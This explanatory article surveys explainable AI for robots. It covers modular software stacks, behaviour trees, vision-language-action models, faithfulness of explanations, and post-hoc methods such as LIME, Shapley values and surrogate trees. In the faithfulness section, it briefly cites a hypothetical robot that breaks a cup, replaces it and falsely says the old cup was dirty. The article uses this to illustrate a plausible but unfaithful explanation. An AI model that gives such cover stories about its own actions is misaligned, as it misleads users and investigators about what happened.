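# Explainable AI for robots and autonomous systems: explaining single models and explaining whole architectures

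## How a robot's software is built and who asks it for explanations

Explainable AI for robots is research on how people can find out why a robot or an automated vehicle did what it did. These machines include home assistants, warehouse robots, robot arms, drones and self-driving cars, and most run many programs at once. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel of automotive and robotics specialists, lists the usual ones: perception software that interprets sensor data, planning software that works out possible actions, control software that executes movement, and monitoring software that detects faults.

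A robot's architecture, or stack, is all of its software, together with the connections, timing rules and shared data. A module is one part of the architecture with a defined job, such as navigation or speech. Some modules contain a learned model, which is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters engineers fitted to data. Others consist of hand-written rules. People who live or work with a robot rarely know where one module ends and the next begins. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of a home-assistance robot ask why it did not go to the kitchen rather than why its pose estimation failed. Research has mostly answered the second kind of question, one module at a time.

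### One request through a modular robot

Suppose someone tells a home robot, "Bring me the coffee from the kitchen." A microphone picks up the sound and a speech module turns it into text. The task planner converts the text into a sequence of skills: drive to the kitchen, find the cup, grasp it, drive back, hand it over. Meanwhile, the robot's sensors (cameras, a laser scanner, encoders in the wheels and joints) constantly take measurements. The localisation module compares these with a stored map to estimate where the robot is. The navigation module plans a path to the kitchen and revises it when a chair or a person blocks the way. In the kitchen, the perception module finds the cup in the camera image and estimates its position in three dimensions. The control module turns the planned movements of the wheels and arm into motor commands many times a second. At the end, the speech module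 announces either that the coffee has arrived or that the robot found none.

Every module relies on output from other modules. If localisation is wrong by a metre, navigation can plan a good path to the wrong counter, perception can correctly report that no cup is there, and the task planner can correctly end the task. Only localisation failed, but the person on the sofa just sees the robot come back without coffee.

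Middleware, the software that carries messages between programs, holds such a robot together. The most common choice is ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for professional and industrial robots. Despite the name it is a set of libraries, tools and conventions that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Operating System 2*, set out how it works. Each program unit is a node, and nodes communicate in three ways:

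- A topic is a named channel on which any node can publish and to which any node can subscribe. The camera driver publishes images on a topic without any record of who reads them.
- A service is a request with a reply. The task planner could use one to look up the coordinates of the kitchen.
- An action is a request for something that takes time. The planner sends the goal "kitchen", navigation returns progress reports and finally a result, and the planner can cancel on the way.

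Macenski and colleagues note that a developer can observe the messages on a topic by subscribing to it, without changing the rest of the system. A program that explains the robot can do the same. It receives the messages that modules send each other, but not the computation inside a neural network unless an engineer chose to publish it. Timing is a second difficulty. ROS 2 nodes exchange messages asynchronously, each at its own rate, and Macenski and colleagues concede that this makes deterministic execution harder to achieve. They also concede that a special-purpose monolithic program can be more efficient for any single, well-defined problem, but they argue for modules because they help with reuse, testing, collaboration and isolating faults.

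### Behaviour trees

A robot's architecture needs a way to decide which skill runs at each moment. Many robots use a behaviour tree, which is a tree of conditions and actions that the software checks in a fixed order. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) traces the idea to the computer-game industry, where developers wanted to reuse pieces of a character's behaviour without rewriting the links between them. The points of the tree are called nodes, like those in ROS, so *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026) uses "BT node" and "ROS node" to distinguish them.

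The root of the tree sends out a signal, called a tick, at a regular frequency. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and it returns Success, Failure or Running. The nodes at the tips of the branches are conditions, which test whether something is true and so never return Running, and actions, which carry out commands. The nodes above them route the ticks.

A simple tree for finding a cup has three nodes: a fallback at the root and, below it from left to right, the condition "Cup found?" and the action "Find cup". A fallback ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that returns Success or Running. It returns Failure only if all of them fail. At the start, the robot has no position for the cup, so the condition returns Failure, the fallback ticks "Find cup", and the robot searches. Once the camera has located the cup, the condition returns Success, so the fallback no longer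 ticks "Find cup" and the search stops.

The root could instead be a sequence with the children "Cup found?" and "Grasp cup". A sequence moves on to the next child only after the previous one has succeeded. If no cup is in view, the condition fails, the sequence returns Failure and the arm stays still. If a cup is in view, the tick reaches "Grasp cup", and the sequence returns Success when the grasp is complete.

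Larger trees nest these pieces, and the robot reacts to changes because the ticks keep coming. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a robot that is carrying a ball to a bin when someone takes the ball out of its gripper and puts it on the floor. The condition "Ball Found" still succeeds, "Ball Close" now fails, and the next tick goes to "Approach Ball". An onlooker who didn't see the ball being taken would see the robot turn round for no apparent reason. The tree contains the exact reason, which is the condition that changed, but not why it changed. If "Cup found?" fails in the kitchen, the tree doesn't show whether the cup was missing, hidden behind the kettle, or in plain view but misclassified as a vase.

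### One network from camera to action

The main alternative to this kind of architecture is a vision-language-action model (VLA), one neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write it as a policy, a function from what the robot observes to what it does next:

π(Aₜ | oₜ), with oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ] and Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁]

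Here Iₜ stands for the camera images at time t, ℓₜ for the instruction, and qₜ for the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. The output Aₜ is a chunk of H future actions. Engineers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on robot data. RT-2, the first VLA, expressed robot actions as text tokens, so the network could generate movements the same way it generates sentences. Most recent models have three to seven billion parameters. A pure VLA takes in the coffee request as words and pixels and outputs arm movements, without producing an intermediate message, such as "cup at this position", that another program could read.

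Not every VLA is so closed. Kadam and Parsa distinguish three patterns. Monolithic models such as RT-2, OpenVLA and π₀ map observations straight to actions. Dual-system models join a slow vision-language network to a fast action network, and pass between them latent features, which are arrays of numbers with no agreed meaning for a human reader. Hierarchical models split the policy at an intermediate step z:

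π(Aₜ | o₀:ₜ) = π_low(Aₜ | Iₜ, qₜ, zₜ) · π_high(zₜ | I₀:ₜ, ℓₜ)

Here zₜ may be a subtask in words ("pick up the cup") or a path drawn on the image. A person can read it, and a separately trained low-level policy carries it out. A hierarchical VLA therefore has something like a module boundary in the middle, although each half is still a large network.

Li and colleagues report that industry is moving toward such end-to-end designs, which are less interpretable and need more testing after development. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the benefits of a modular design. It compares a robot-arm system built from separate perception, planning and execution modules with π₀.₅-DROID, a VLA fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations. Over 165 trials in 28 scenes, the modular system succeeded 98 times and the VLA 55 times. The VLA did slightly better on simple pick-and-place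 (27 of 40 against 22 of 40) but worse when the scene contained distracting objects or the task had several steps.

In a separate run of 173 trials, the team traced each of TiPToP's 55 failures to a module. Grasping accounted for 31, errors in the reconstructed shape of objects for 13, the vision-language model that identifies objects for 6, and the planner for 5. Shen and colleagues say this is difficult to do for an end-to-end policy, which seems right, though they did not try it on the VLA. Many grasps failed after a neural network had scored them highly, and tracing those failures to the grasp network does not explain the high scores. Because TiPToP is modular but contains many learned models, explaining its behavior requires examining both the architecture and the individual models.

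### What counts as an explanation

Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, give the field's most explicit definition of an explainable autonomous robot as one with a mechanism for estimating what its user is thinking and another for presenting its plans in a form the user easily understands. They break this into four requirements: a space of states and actions that a person can interpret, an estimate of how the user would plan, a way to pick out the information the user lacks, and a means of putting that information into words or pictures.

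Their formula, in slightly simplified notation, starts from a planner that takes a decision-making space Π (the possible states, actions and costs) and a constraint τ, such as optimality, and returns a policy: plan(Π, τ) = π. The robot also holds an estimate of the user's version, plan_U(Π_U, τ_U) = π_U. Where π and π_U differ, the user has reason to ask why. An explanation ε is whatever closes the gap:

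plan_U(Π_U + ε, τ_U) = π

Sakai and Nagai give the example of a user who asks for a cold fizzy drink, believing there is one in the refrigerator, and sees the robot head for the pantry. The answer "Your younger brother drank it this morning" gives the user the missing fact. Knowing it, the user would have gone to the pantry too. Sakai and Nagai explicitly exclude reciting the whole policy as an answer to a "why" question.

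The user in this example has a contrastive question, one of the form "why A and not B?", where A is the pantry and B is the refrigerator. People often leave B unspoken, so the robot has to infer it from what they expected. This inference is the hard part of applying the definition in practice. Sakai and Nagai found no method in their review that estimated a person's internal model well.

They also separate goal-driven explanation, which answers "why this action?", from data-driven explanation, which answers "why this output?" and belongs to mainstream explainable AI. Citing stripes as the basis for the label "zebra" is a data-driven explanation, while the younger brother example is goal-driven. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019), a review of 62 papers, made the same distinction and gave a reason why goal-driven explanation matters: people readily attribute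 beliefs and intentions to robots, so a user who gets no explanation makes one up, and acting on a wrong one can be dangerous.

Sakai and Nagai go further and hold that data-driven explanations are useful only for debugging. This is too strong for a robot that sees with a neural network. Suppose the can was in the refrigerator but the detector missed it. The question is still about the robot's action, but the correct answer depends on the detector's output.

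A further distinction, between plausibility and faithfulness, applies to both kinds. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a robot, a faithful explanation reports what actually produced the behaviour. Sakai and Nagai give an example of an explanation that is plausible but false. A robot breaks a cup, buys a replacement, and says it did so "because the old cup was dirty". This explanation still satisfies their formula, since a user who believed the old cup was dirty would have expected the robot to buy a new one. An explanation can therefore lead a user to the right prediction without being faithful, so prediction and faithfulness need separate tests.

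This can happen without any intent to deceive. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a text generator that learns from example explanations and then produces a rationale for another model's decision. The generator is trained to write what explanations usually contain, which doesn't guarantee that its rationale describes how the other model reached the decision.

### Who asks

Researchers divide the audience for explanations in different ways. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists three classes: end-users and society, technical groups, and regulators together with insurers. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, lists five, including bystanders, certification agencies and lawyers. IEEE (2022), the engineers' professional body, published the finished standard that March.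 Four kinds of asker cover most cases, and the example of the missing coffee shows how much their needs differ.

The user wants to know why there is no coffee and whether to ask again. A short answer in everyday words is enough. An operator, who supervises the robot and can take over, needs to know whether to step in now. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) warns that too much detail can delay the operator's decisions at a critical moment. The engineer wants a detailed technical explanation that identifies the module and the message where things first went wrong.

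An investigator arrives later, perhaps after the robot has scalded someone, and has to establish what happened and who is liable. The investigator needs a faithful explanation, because a convincing but unfaithful one could put the blame on the wrong party. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) adds that explanations after the event reach operators, developers and courts, who still have access to the robot, but generally don't reach a stranger who passes it on the pavement. That person needs information during the encounter and may not speak the language the robot uses.

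Much of the research that serves these people falls under three headings. A post-hoc explanation is computed for a finished model from its inputs and outputs or its gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input), without changing the model. A causal explanation uses a model of causes to identify what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Interface-based explanations are named for how they reach a person, which may be through speech, a display, a replay or the robot's own movement. The headings can overlap, because "post-hoc" and "causal" describe how a program computes an explanation and "interface-based" describes how a person receives it. Love and colleagues' robot uses a post-hoc method to explain its recipe recommendations and a causal model to explain its requests for human help, and puts both explanations into ordinary sentences.

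## Explaining a model, a module and a whole architecture

When the robot comes back without coffee, a researcher could try to explain the network that looked for the cup, the perception module that runs this network, or the whole architecture. In the definition given by *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), an explaining system S_E explains some fact X about a system S_X for a target group G and with a goal θ. X is the missing coffee in all three cases, but S_X differs, and the researcher's choice of S_X limits which answers are possible.

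### What a complete answer contains

Explaining a learned model means explaining only the function y = f(x). An object detector, for example, turns an image into a list of objects with confidence scores. It has no information about the time or earlier images unless engineers include it in x.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, describe what a complete explanation of such a function requires. They represent the model as a loop-free graph of operations and divide it into subgraphs. Each subgraph needs a hypothesis about what it does and evidence that the hypothesis is true. If a subgraph computes β₁(age − 50)² + β₀ with β₁ positive, the hypothesis could be that risk follows a U-shaped curve with its minimum at age 50. The evidence is that the derivative is zero there and the second derivative is positive.

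Explaining every subgraph is not enough, because "composition itself requires explanation." Someone may know that one subgraph computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure without knowing whether the model adds or multiplies the two. Merry and colleagues fully explain a statistical model of cardiovascular risk that clinicians in New Zealand use. A robot's vision network is far harder to explain. They also point out that a model can be completely explained and still be wrong about the world.

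A module wraps a function, learned or hand-written, in settings, memory and failure conditions:

(yₜ, mₜ, rₜ) = g(xₜ, mₜ₋₁; p)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, p is the settings, mₜ is what the module remembers, yₜ is its output, and rₜ is its status (running, success or failure). A complete answer about a module gives its inputs, settings and memory contents, the condition that ended the run, and the changes that would have led to a different result. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) presents a method that provides much of this information for behaviour trees. The method builds a causal model from the tree's structure and background knowledge about the robot's state, then searches the model for several different changes that would have produced B instead of A.

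An architecture adds the interactions between modules: which one reads whose output, how often each runs, how long each waits, when one hands over to another, and what data they share. A complete answer to a question about the system's behavior traces the outcome back through the messages and their arrival times. It includes effects that travel through the physical world, such as a wheel movement that changes what the camera sees next. It only has to cover that question, and home users don't want the message log. In *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), the report of a research seminar, Nico Hochgeschwender of the German Aerospace Center argued that explanations of autonomous systems need to take the full software stack into account.

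### A worked example

The following example is invented. A robot has to find a person before it can ask for help. Its detection network gives each camera frame a confidence score between 0 and 1 that a person is present. The module around the network counts a frame if the score is 0.6 or more, reports success after five such frames in a row, and reports failure if it has not succeeded after eight frames. Someone is standing in front of the robot the whole time. The scores are:

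0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.55, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7

The count rises to three, drops to zero at frame 4, and is at four when the module stops. A ninth frame would have scored 0.7. The robot announces that it found nobody.

| Single change | Result | Where the changed value sits |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 4 scores 0.6 | Success at frame 5 | Output of the network |
| Threshold of 0.5 | Success at frame 5 | Setting of the module |
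| Four frames in a row required | Success at frame 8 | Setting of the module |
| Limit of nine frames | Success at frame 9 | Setting of the module |

Any one of these changes would have been enough, but only the first concerns the network. A perfect explanation of the network would identify exactly which pixels and internal computations lowered frame 4's score to 0.55, and would still miss the other three changes. It also would not show that a single low score mattered, because a detector that does well on seven frames out of eight appears to work.

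The answer should name a change that the person asking can make. Someone in front of the robot can stand still or step into better light, an engineer can adjust the settings, and whoever trains the network can collect more images like frame 4.

Real robots fail in similar ways. In one situation that Love and colleagues staged, their home robot detected a person, but not for long enough to count as a stable detection. They forced some of the failures by changing default settings, including the tolerance for variance in a person's estimated position. The cause of such a failure is a value that an engineer set, so no analysis of a neural network would find it.

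### Why explanations of the parts may not add up

The example supports a more general argument, which rests on three premises:

- The robot's behaviour depends on how its parts interact.
- The person asking doesn't know which part to ask about.
- An explanation of a part takes that part's inputs as given.

Explaining each part separately therefore does not explain the whole system. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about software agents built on language models. Most interpretability techniques, it argues, come from work on static models and are a poor fit for systems whose decisions compound over time. The specialists on Li and colleagues' panel likewise wanted engineers to evaluate the complete system rather than isolated algorithms. Neither paper tests the claim by experiment.

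The best evidence on how components interact comes from outside robotics. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a program that captions photographs in three steps in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*. A visual detector lists words describing the image, a language model writes 500 candidate sentences from those words without access to the image, and a ranker picks the sentence that fits best. The team paid online workers to correct the output of one component at a time, fed the corrections back into the program, and had people rate the new captions for 1,000 images. Without corrections, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector alone raised this to 68.0%, the language model alone to 59.3%, the ranker alone to 73.6%, and all three to 86.9%.

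On average, the three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the joint gain of 29.1. But correcting one part could make an individual caption worse. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer next to a teddy bear. After workers corrected the list, the language model gave a bear in glasses a low probability and described a person wearing glasses instead. People ask robots about individual events, so the average is of little use to them.

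In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in the kind of software a self-driving car might use. One model estimates disparity, the shift of each point between a left and a right camera image, which is used to calculate depth. A second model uses the result to detect cars. The team lowered the first model's test error from 1.28 to 1.21 and retrained the car detector on the new output, but the detector's average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75. Wu and colleagues think the improved model became more accurate on nearby points but less accurate on distant ones, and most cars in the data are far away. That explanation seems right, and it requires considering both models together, because it depends on which of the first model's errors affect the second.

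The parts of a system do interact, though not every failure involves an interaction. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) describe many ways separately built components interfere with each other, but they concede that dividing a system into imperfectly separated parts works most of the time.

The premise about the asker would show only that people can't get at the explanations of the parts, not that those explanations lack anything. Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why robots should be technical* that people without technical training often fail to trace a robot's error to its origin because they picture the robot as working like a human. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched videos or read reports of household robots at work.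 The largest category, at 21.4%, was about details of how the robot carried out its task. Novices asked more than experienced users did about simple facts, such as what the robot had done. Participants rated "why" questions second-lowest in importance of all the categories. Many of these people needed a reliable record of events more than an explainer for any one module, although they were imagining questions for a robot in a video rather than sorting out a failed errand of their own.

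Users can also overcome this ignorance. In an online simulation, *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (2021) found that a visual programming interface taught non-experts about a robot's control architecture, and that users who knew more about the architecture were significantly better at achieving the interaction's goal. Alternatively, a program can choose the part for the user, as Love and colleagues' robot does. The premise is therefore a good reason to build a single place to ask questions, but it does little to show that local explanations are inadequate once someone has found the right one.

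An explanation of why the network gave frame 4 a score of 0.55 starts from the pixels of frame 4. It may end with "the image was blurred", but the reason for the blur lies outside the network. Any explanation of a function has this limit, almost by definition. But one module's input is usually another module's output, so the asker could then look for an explanation in the module that produced that input.

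### When a chain of local explanations is enough

Kästner and colleagues use a program that computes taxes to show how well this can work. One component calculates income, another calculates deductions, and a third writes the tax return. Each has a specification that determines whether its output is correct for its input. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault is in the income component, and finding it doesn't require a theory of the whole program.

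Software engineers have turned this kind of checking into a procedure called algorithmic debugging, described in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026). The debugger arranges the steps of a computation as a tree and prompts the developer to say whether a step's result was right for its input. Each answer rules out part of the tree, until only the faulty step remains.

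Learned models can form a chain too. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) extends a method based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The extended method passes credit for the final output backwards through each model to the original inputs, and it works for series that mix neural networks, decision trees and linear models. According to the paper, institutions often can't share proprietary models, which rules out methods that need access to the whole series. Robot makers who buy modules from several suppliers could face the same problem.

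A chain of local explanations would be enough to explain the missing coffee from the previous section. Asking about each module in turn leads from the task planner back through perception and navigation to the error in localisation. Shen and colleagues traced each of 55 robot-arm failures to one module, which suggests that such cases are common, although it doesn't show whether a second module could also have prevented the failure.

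A chain works only if there is one fault, one path from it to the outcome, and a recording of the signals in between. Nushi and colleagues say their own method similarly requires modules with clearly defined inputs and outputs, data between them that a person can interpret, and no loops. In the coffee example, the recording would also have to include the robot's true position, which no module published.

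Some designs try to ensure in advance that the necessary information is recorded. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* routes all of a robot's information through one central component, so that it is available when somebody asks for an explanation. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a proposal that attaches a local explanatory component to each observable part of a system and connects them all to a central one called Spotlight. Both designs are based on the assumption that local explanations need something to join them. Merry and colleagues' point about composition therefore still holds despite the objection, but when one component's output simply becomes another's input, one sentence is enough to explain the connection.

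### Feedback, timing and compensation

The tax program runs once, from top to bottom, but Shaw and colleagues point out that a driving system runs each module hundreds or thousands of times in a single scenario, and that its outputs change what the sensors measure next.

Suppose the invented robot turns towards a person as soon as three frames in a row look promising. Turning blurs frame 4, so the score drops to 0.55 and the count returns to zero. The local explanations are that the network gave a blurred image a low score, the counter reset as designed, and navigation turned towards a real person. All three are correct, but none explains the failure, which happened because detecting the person triggered the movement that spoiled the detection.

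One could unroll the loop in time and treat every run of every module as a separate link, but four modules running ten times a second would produce 2,400 links a minute. Shaw and colleagues expect algorithmic debugging trees for autonomous driving to become too large for people to assess. The procedure also assumes that a developer can reproduce each step, which conditions on a real road may prevent.

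Timing can also cause a failure, even when the content of every message is right. Suppose the eight-frame limit is really a 0.8-second limit set by the task planner, and the camera normally delivers ten frames a second. Then another program slows the computer down, and only four frames arrive before time runs out. The robot can't collect the five good frames it needs, even if the network gives all four a perfect score. A log of scores without arrival times would show four perfect scores followed by a failure.

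Compensation is harder to notice, since it hides faults while the robot is working well. Nushi and colleagues observe that engineers may tune a component to suppress the errors of the one before it. Kästner and colleagues add that learned models can come to do this in training. Wu and colleagues construct a small case in which two models make opposite errors and a third combines their outputs into perfect answers, so correcting one of the two makes the final result worse. Similarly, suppose a robot arm's depth camera reads three centimetres short and its grasping module has learned to reach three centimetres further. If a technician installs an accurate camera, the grasps start to miss. The grasping module behaves exactly as before, so a technician checking what changed would find only the camera, whose output is now correct.

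Blame is also hard to assign when there is no specification to check against. In one of Nushi and colleagues' examples, the program described a blender on top of a cake in a photograph that contained no blender. The detector had proposed the word "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model had built an odd sentence around it, and the ranker had chosen that sentence. Each component performed somewhat badly, but none violated a stated rule. The invented robot's score of 0.55 is just as ambiguous, because no specification defines what score a blurred image of a person should get.

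These difficulties remain when a single vision-language-action model replaces the modules. This removes many of the hand-offs between modules, but also the readable signals needed to link explanations into a chain. The arm still moves the objects that the camera films, and the network's actions still have to reach the motors on time.

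## Post-hoc explanation of perception and control models

The hypothetical robot in the previous section lost count because its detector gave one camera frame a score of 0.55. An engineer can use a post-hoc method to investigate why the detector gave that score. Most post-hoc methods came from research on labelling images. Some need the network's gradients. Others only need to run the model again on altered inputs, so they work just as well on a hand-written planner.

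### Saliency maps and occlusion

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how much it matters to the model's output. The simplest version uses the gradient. If S(x) is the score for "person" when the input is the image x, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel value changes slightly. The software computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network and displays their sizes as a heat map. In the robot's frame, bright pixels along the person's legs would mean that small changes there affect the score most. They would not show that blur lowered the score, because a sharp picture of the same person differs from the blurred one by a large change.

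Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe the common variants. Several address saturation, the problem that a score near its ceiling barely responds to small changes even in the pixels it depends on. Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the pixel's own value. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image x̄, such as a black one, and adds up the gradients on the way to the real image:

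E_IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. GradCAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, which gives a coarser map of regions. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, and guided GradCAM multiplies the resulting map by the GradCAM map.

Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers a region R of the input x, runs the network again and records the drop in the score, S(x) − S(x with R covered). If covering the legs lowers the score from 0.55 to 0.40, the legs are credited with 0.15. That number depends on what covers them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) list a grey mask, a blur and the background colour among the choices in use, and warn that the covered images may be unlike anything the network was built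 to handle.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes several parts of the input at once and fits a simple model to the results. The program first divides the input into parts, such as patches of an image. It then makes altered copies with different parts switched off, runs the original model on each copy, and looks for the linear model that best reproduces the outputs:

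minimise over w: Σ π(z) · [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d)]²

Here zⱼ is 1 if part j is present and 0 if it is missing, f(z) is the original model's output for that copy, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the real input. The full objective adds a penalty for complicated explanations. The coefficients w₁ to w_d are the explanation.

Suppose a robot takes a 1.5-metre detour around a chair and a bin. LIME removes the obstacles from the robot's map in every combination, and the planner computes a new path for each one.

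| Chair | Bin | Planner's detour | Weight | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 1.5 m | 1 | 1.4 m |
| present | removed | 0.2 m | 0.5 | 0.4 m |
| removed | present | 0.4 m | 0.5 | 0.6 m |
| removed | removed | 0 m | 0.25 | −0.4 m |

The best fit is −0.4 + 0.8 × chair + 1.0 × bin, with a weighted squared error of 0.09. Coefficients of 0.2 and 0.4 with no constant would match the last three rows exactly, but their prediction for the real scene would be off by 0.9 metres, giving an error of 0.81.

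Neither obstacle has much effect alone. The robot takes the long detour because together they close a gap, and a linear model has no term for this combined effect. Someone who reads only the coefficients will therefore think that each obstacle pushes the robot aside by about a metre. The impossible detour of −0.4 metres is a sign of the bad fit, but LIME's usual output doesn't include it.

Shapley values divide the same 1.5 metres by averaging over the orders in which the obstacles can be added. The chair adds 0.2 metres if it comes first and 1.1 if it comes second, so its share is 0.65. The bin adds 0.4 or 1.3, so its share is 0.85. The two shares add up to exactly 1.5, which LIME's coefficients don't guarantee. But they split the joint effect equally, so the reader still can't tell that the obstacles had a joint effect. With d obstacles there are 2ᵈ combinations, so programs usually have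 to estimate the values from a sample.

### LIME on a mobile robot

Halilović and Krivić (2024), in *Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN*, applied LIME to the local planner of a TIAGo service robot. A global planner had already drawn a route through a doorway. The local planner, which is conventional software rather than a learned model, computes the next stretch of movement from that route and a costmap, a small map of nearby obstacles. To explain how far the local path strayed from the global route, LIME divided the costmap into obstacle segments, replaced some of them with free space, and reran the planner on each altered map. Segments that increased the deviation appeared in green and segments that reduced it in red.

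The paper shows three cases. In the first, the doorway was free but the robot stood too close to the right-hand wall, and LIME coloured that wall green and the left-hand wall red. In the second, a chair blocked the doorway and the robot stopped and turned on the spot. LIME coloured the chair green, and it coloured the wall red because the planner could have found a way round if the wall had not been there. In the third, a bin blocked one of two openings, and LIME attributed the detour more to the bin than to the obstacle between the openings. These explanations agree with common sense, but the paper does not measure how well the linear models fitted the planner, and the chair and bin in the table show why that matters.

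The set-up does avoid one weakness of occlusion, which is that a grey square in a photograph is an odd input for a vision network. Removing an obstacle leaves free floor, an ordinary input for a planner. Halilović and Krivić also used a deterministic planner, because a randomised one might change its path for reasons unrelated to the missing obstacle.

The main obstacle to using LIME was its speed. It had to call the planner once for every altered map, so it could not keep up with a robot that replanned every 200 milliseconds. Halilović and Krivić therefore trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second learns to spot fakes, on 240 pairs of costmaps and LIME pictures. It produced an explanation in 0.25 seconds on average. Judging by eye, they found that its pictures were somewhat blurred but gave the same explanation as LIME's.

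The fast version never calls the planner, a limitation the paper doesn't discuss. Its trained network takes the costmap and both paths and returns the picture that LIME would probably have produced. If an engineer changed the planner's settings and the planner still chose the same path, LIME might return a different picture, but the network would return the old one.

Later work on robot navigation draws on other kinds of reasoning and focuses more on the person receiving the explanation. Halilović (2025), in *Explainable Robot Navigation*, combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning and models people's preferences. In AIhub's *Interview with Amar Halilovic* (2025), he describes planning the timing, duration and form of explanations. *Trust Through Transparency* (2025) uses vision-language models to explain how robots move among people, while Love and colleagues' home robot still uses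 LIME as one of several component explainers. Improving the timing and wording of an explanation does not correct errors that arise when a linear model, such as the one LIME fits, misses an interaction between features.

### Surrogate decision trees

LIME fits a new simple model around each decision. A surrogate decision tree imitates the whole policy. Engineers record the robot's state and its behaviour at many moments. An algorithm then finds the question about the state that best separates the behaviours, splits the records by the answer, and repeats this within each group. Every path from the root to a tip reads as a rule. Fidelity is the share of the N recorded states in which the tree T and the policy π choose the same behaviour:

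fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[T(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)]

Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, built a surrogate decision tree for uncrewed boats that run software from SeeByte, a maritime autonomy company. Their program read eight ROS topics and reduced them to five variables, such as the current objective and whether the boat had found an obstacle. From these, the tree predicted which of six behaviours was active, among them transit, survey and obstacle avoidance. Ten simulated missions produced 5,056 records. A readable tree with at most 15 leaves was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a neural network trained on the same records.

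In a trial with two real boats on the Charles River in Boston, the tree reached 99% on 1,331 records. This may overstate the gain, because the trial left out holding position, one of the behaviours the tree had confused in simulation.

Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that many of the errors came from a state inside the boat's software that none of the five variables captured. A tree's explanations are limited to causes that its designers included as variables.

 

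In one scenario, the boat had begun its survey, but the progress variable still had a misleading value, and the system produced a false explanation. The tree had used three variables for that prediction, while SHAP, a program that computes Shapley values, attributed it only to the current objective. The two explanations of this small tree therefore gave different causes, which is a separate problem from whether the tree resembled the boat's software.

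High fidelity would not show that the tree gives the policy's actual reasons either. Suppose the boat's software always marks "obstacle found" and "plan not ready" at the same moment, but only the first triggers avoidance. A tree that checks the second will agree with the policy every time but give the wrong reason for the avoidance.

### Estimated probability of success

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring more reward. Many methods store a Q-value, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s, with each reward reduced by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. "I moved right because the Q-value was 0.621" is no use to most people, so Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, replace the Q-value with the probability of completing the task, which they estimate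 in three ways.

The first is a count. Of all the times the robot took action a in state s, the program records the share that belonged to successful attempts. This needs a memory that keeps growing. The second method learns a separate table of probabilities during training:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α is the learning rate, and φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The third method needs no extra memory. If a reward R lies n steps away, then Q ≈ Rγⁿ, and the program converts the Q-value directly:

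P ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1, limited to the range from 0 to 1

With R = 1, a Q-value of 0.621 becomes 89.7%. Cruz and colleagues tested all three methods on a simulated robot that had to cross six rooms, and averaged the results over 20 training runs. Measured against the count, the third method's mean squared error was below 0.01 for every action from the starting room, and the second method's was between 0.011 and 0.018.

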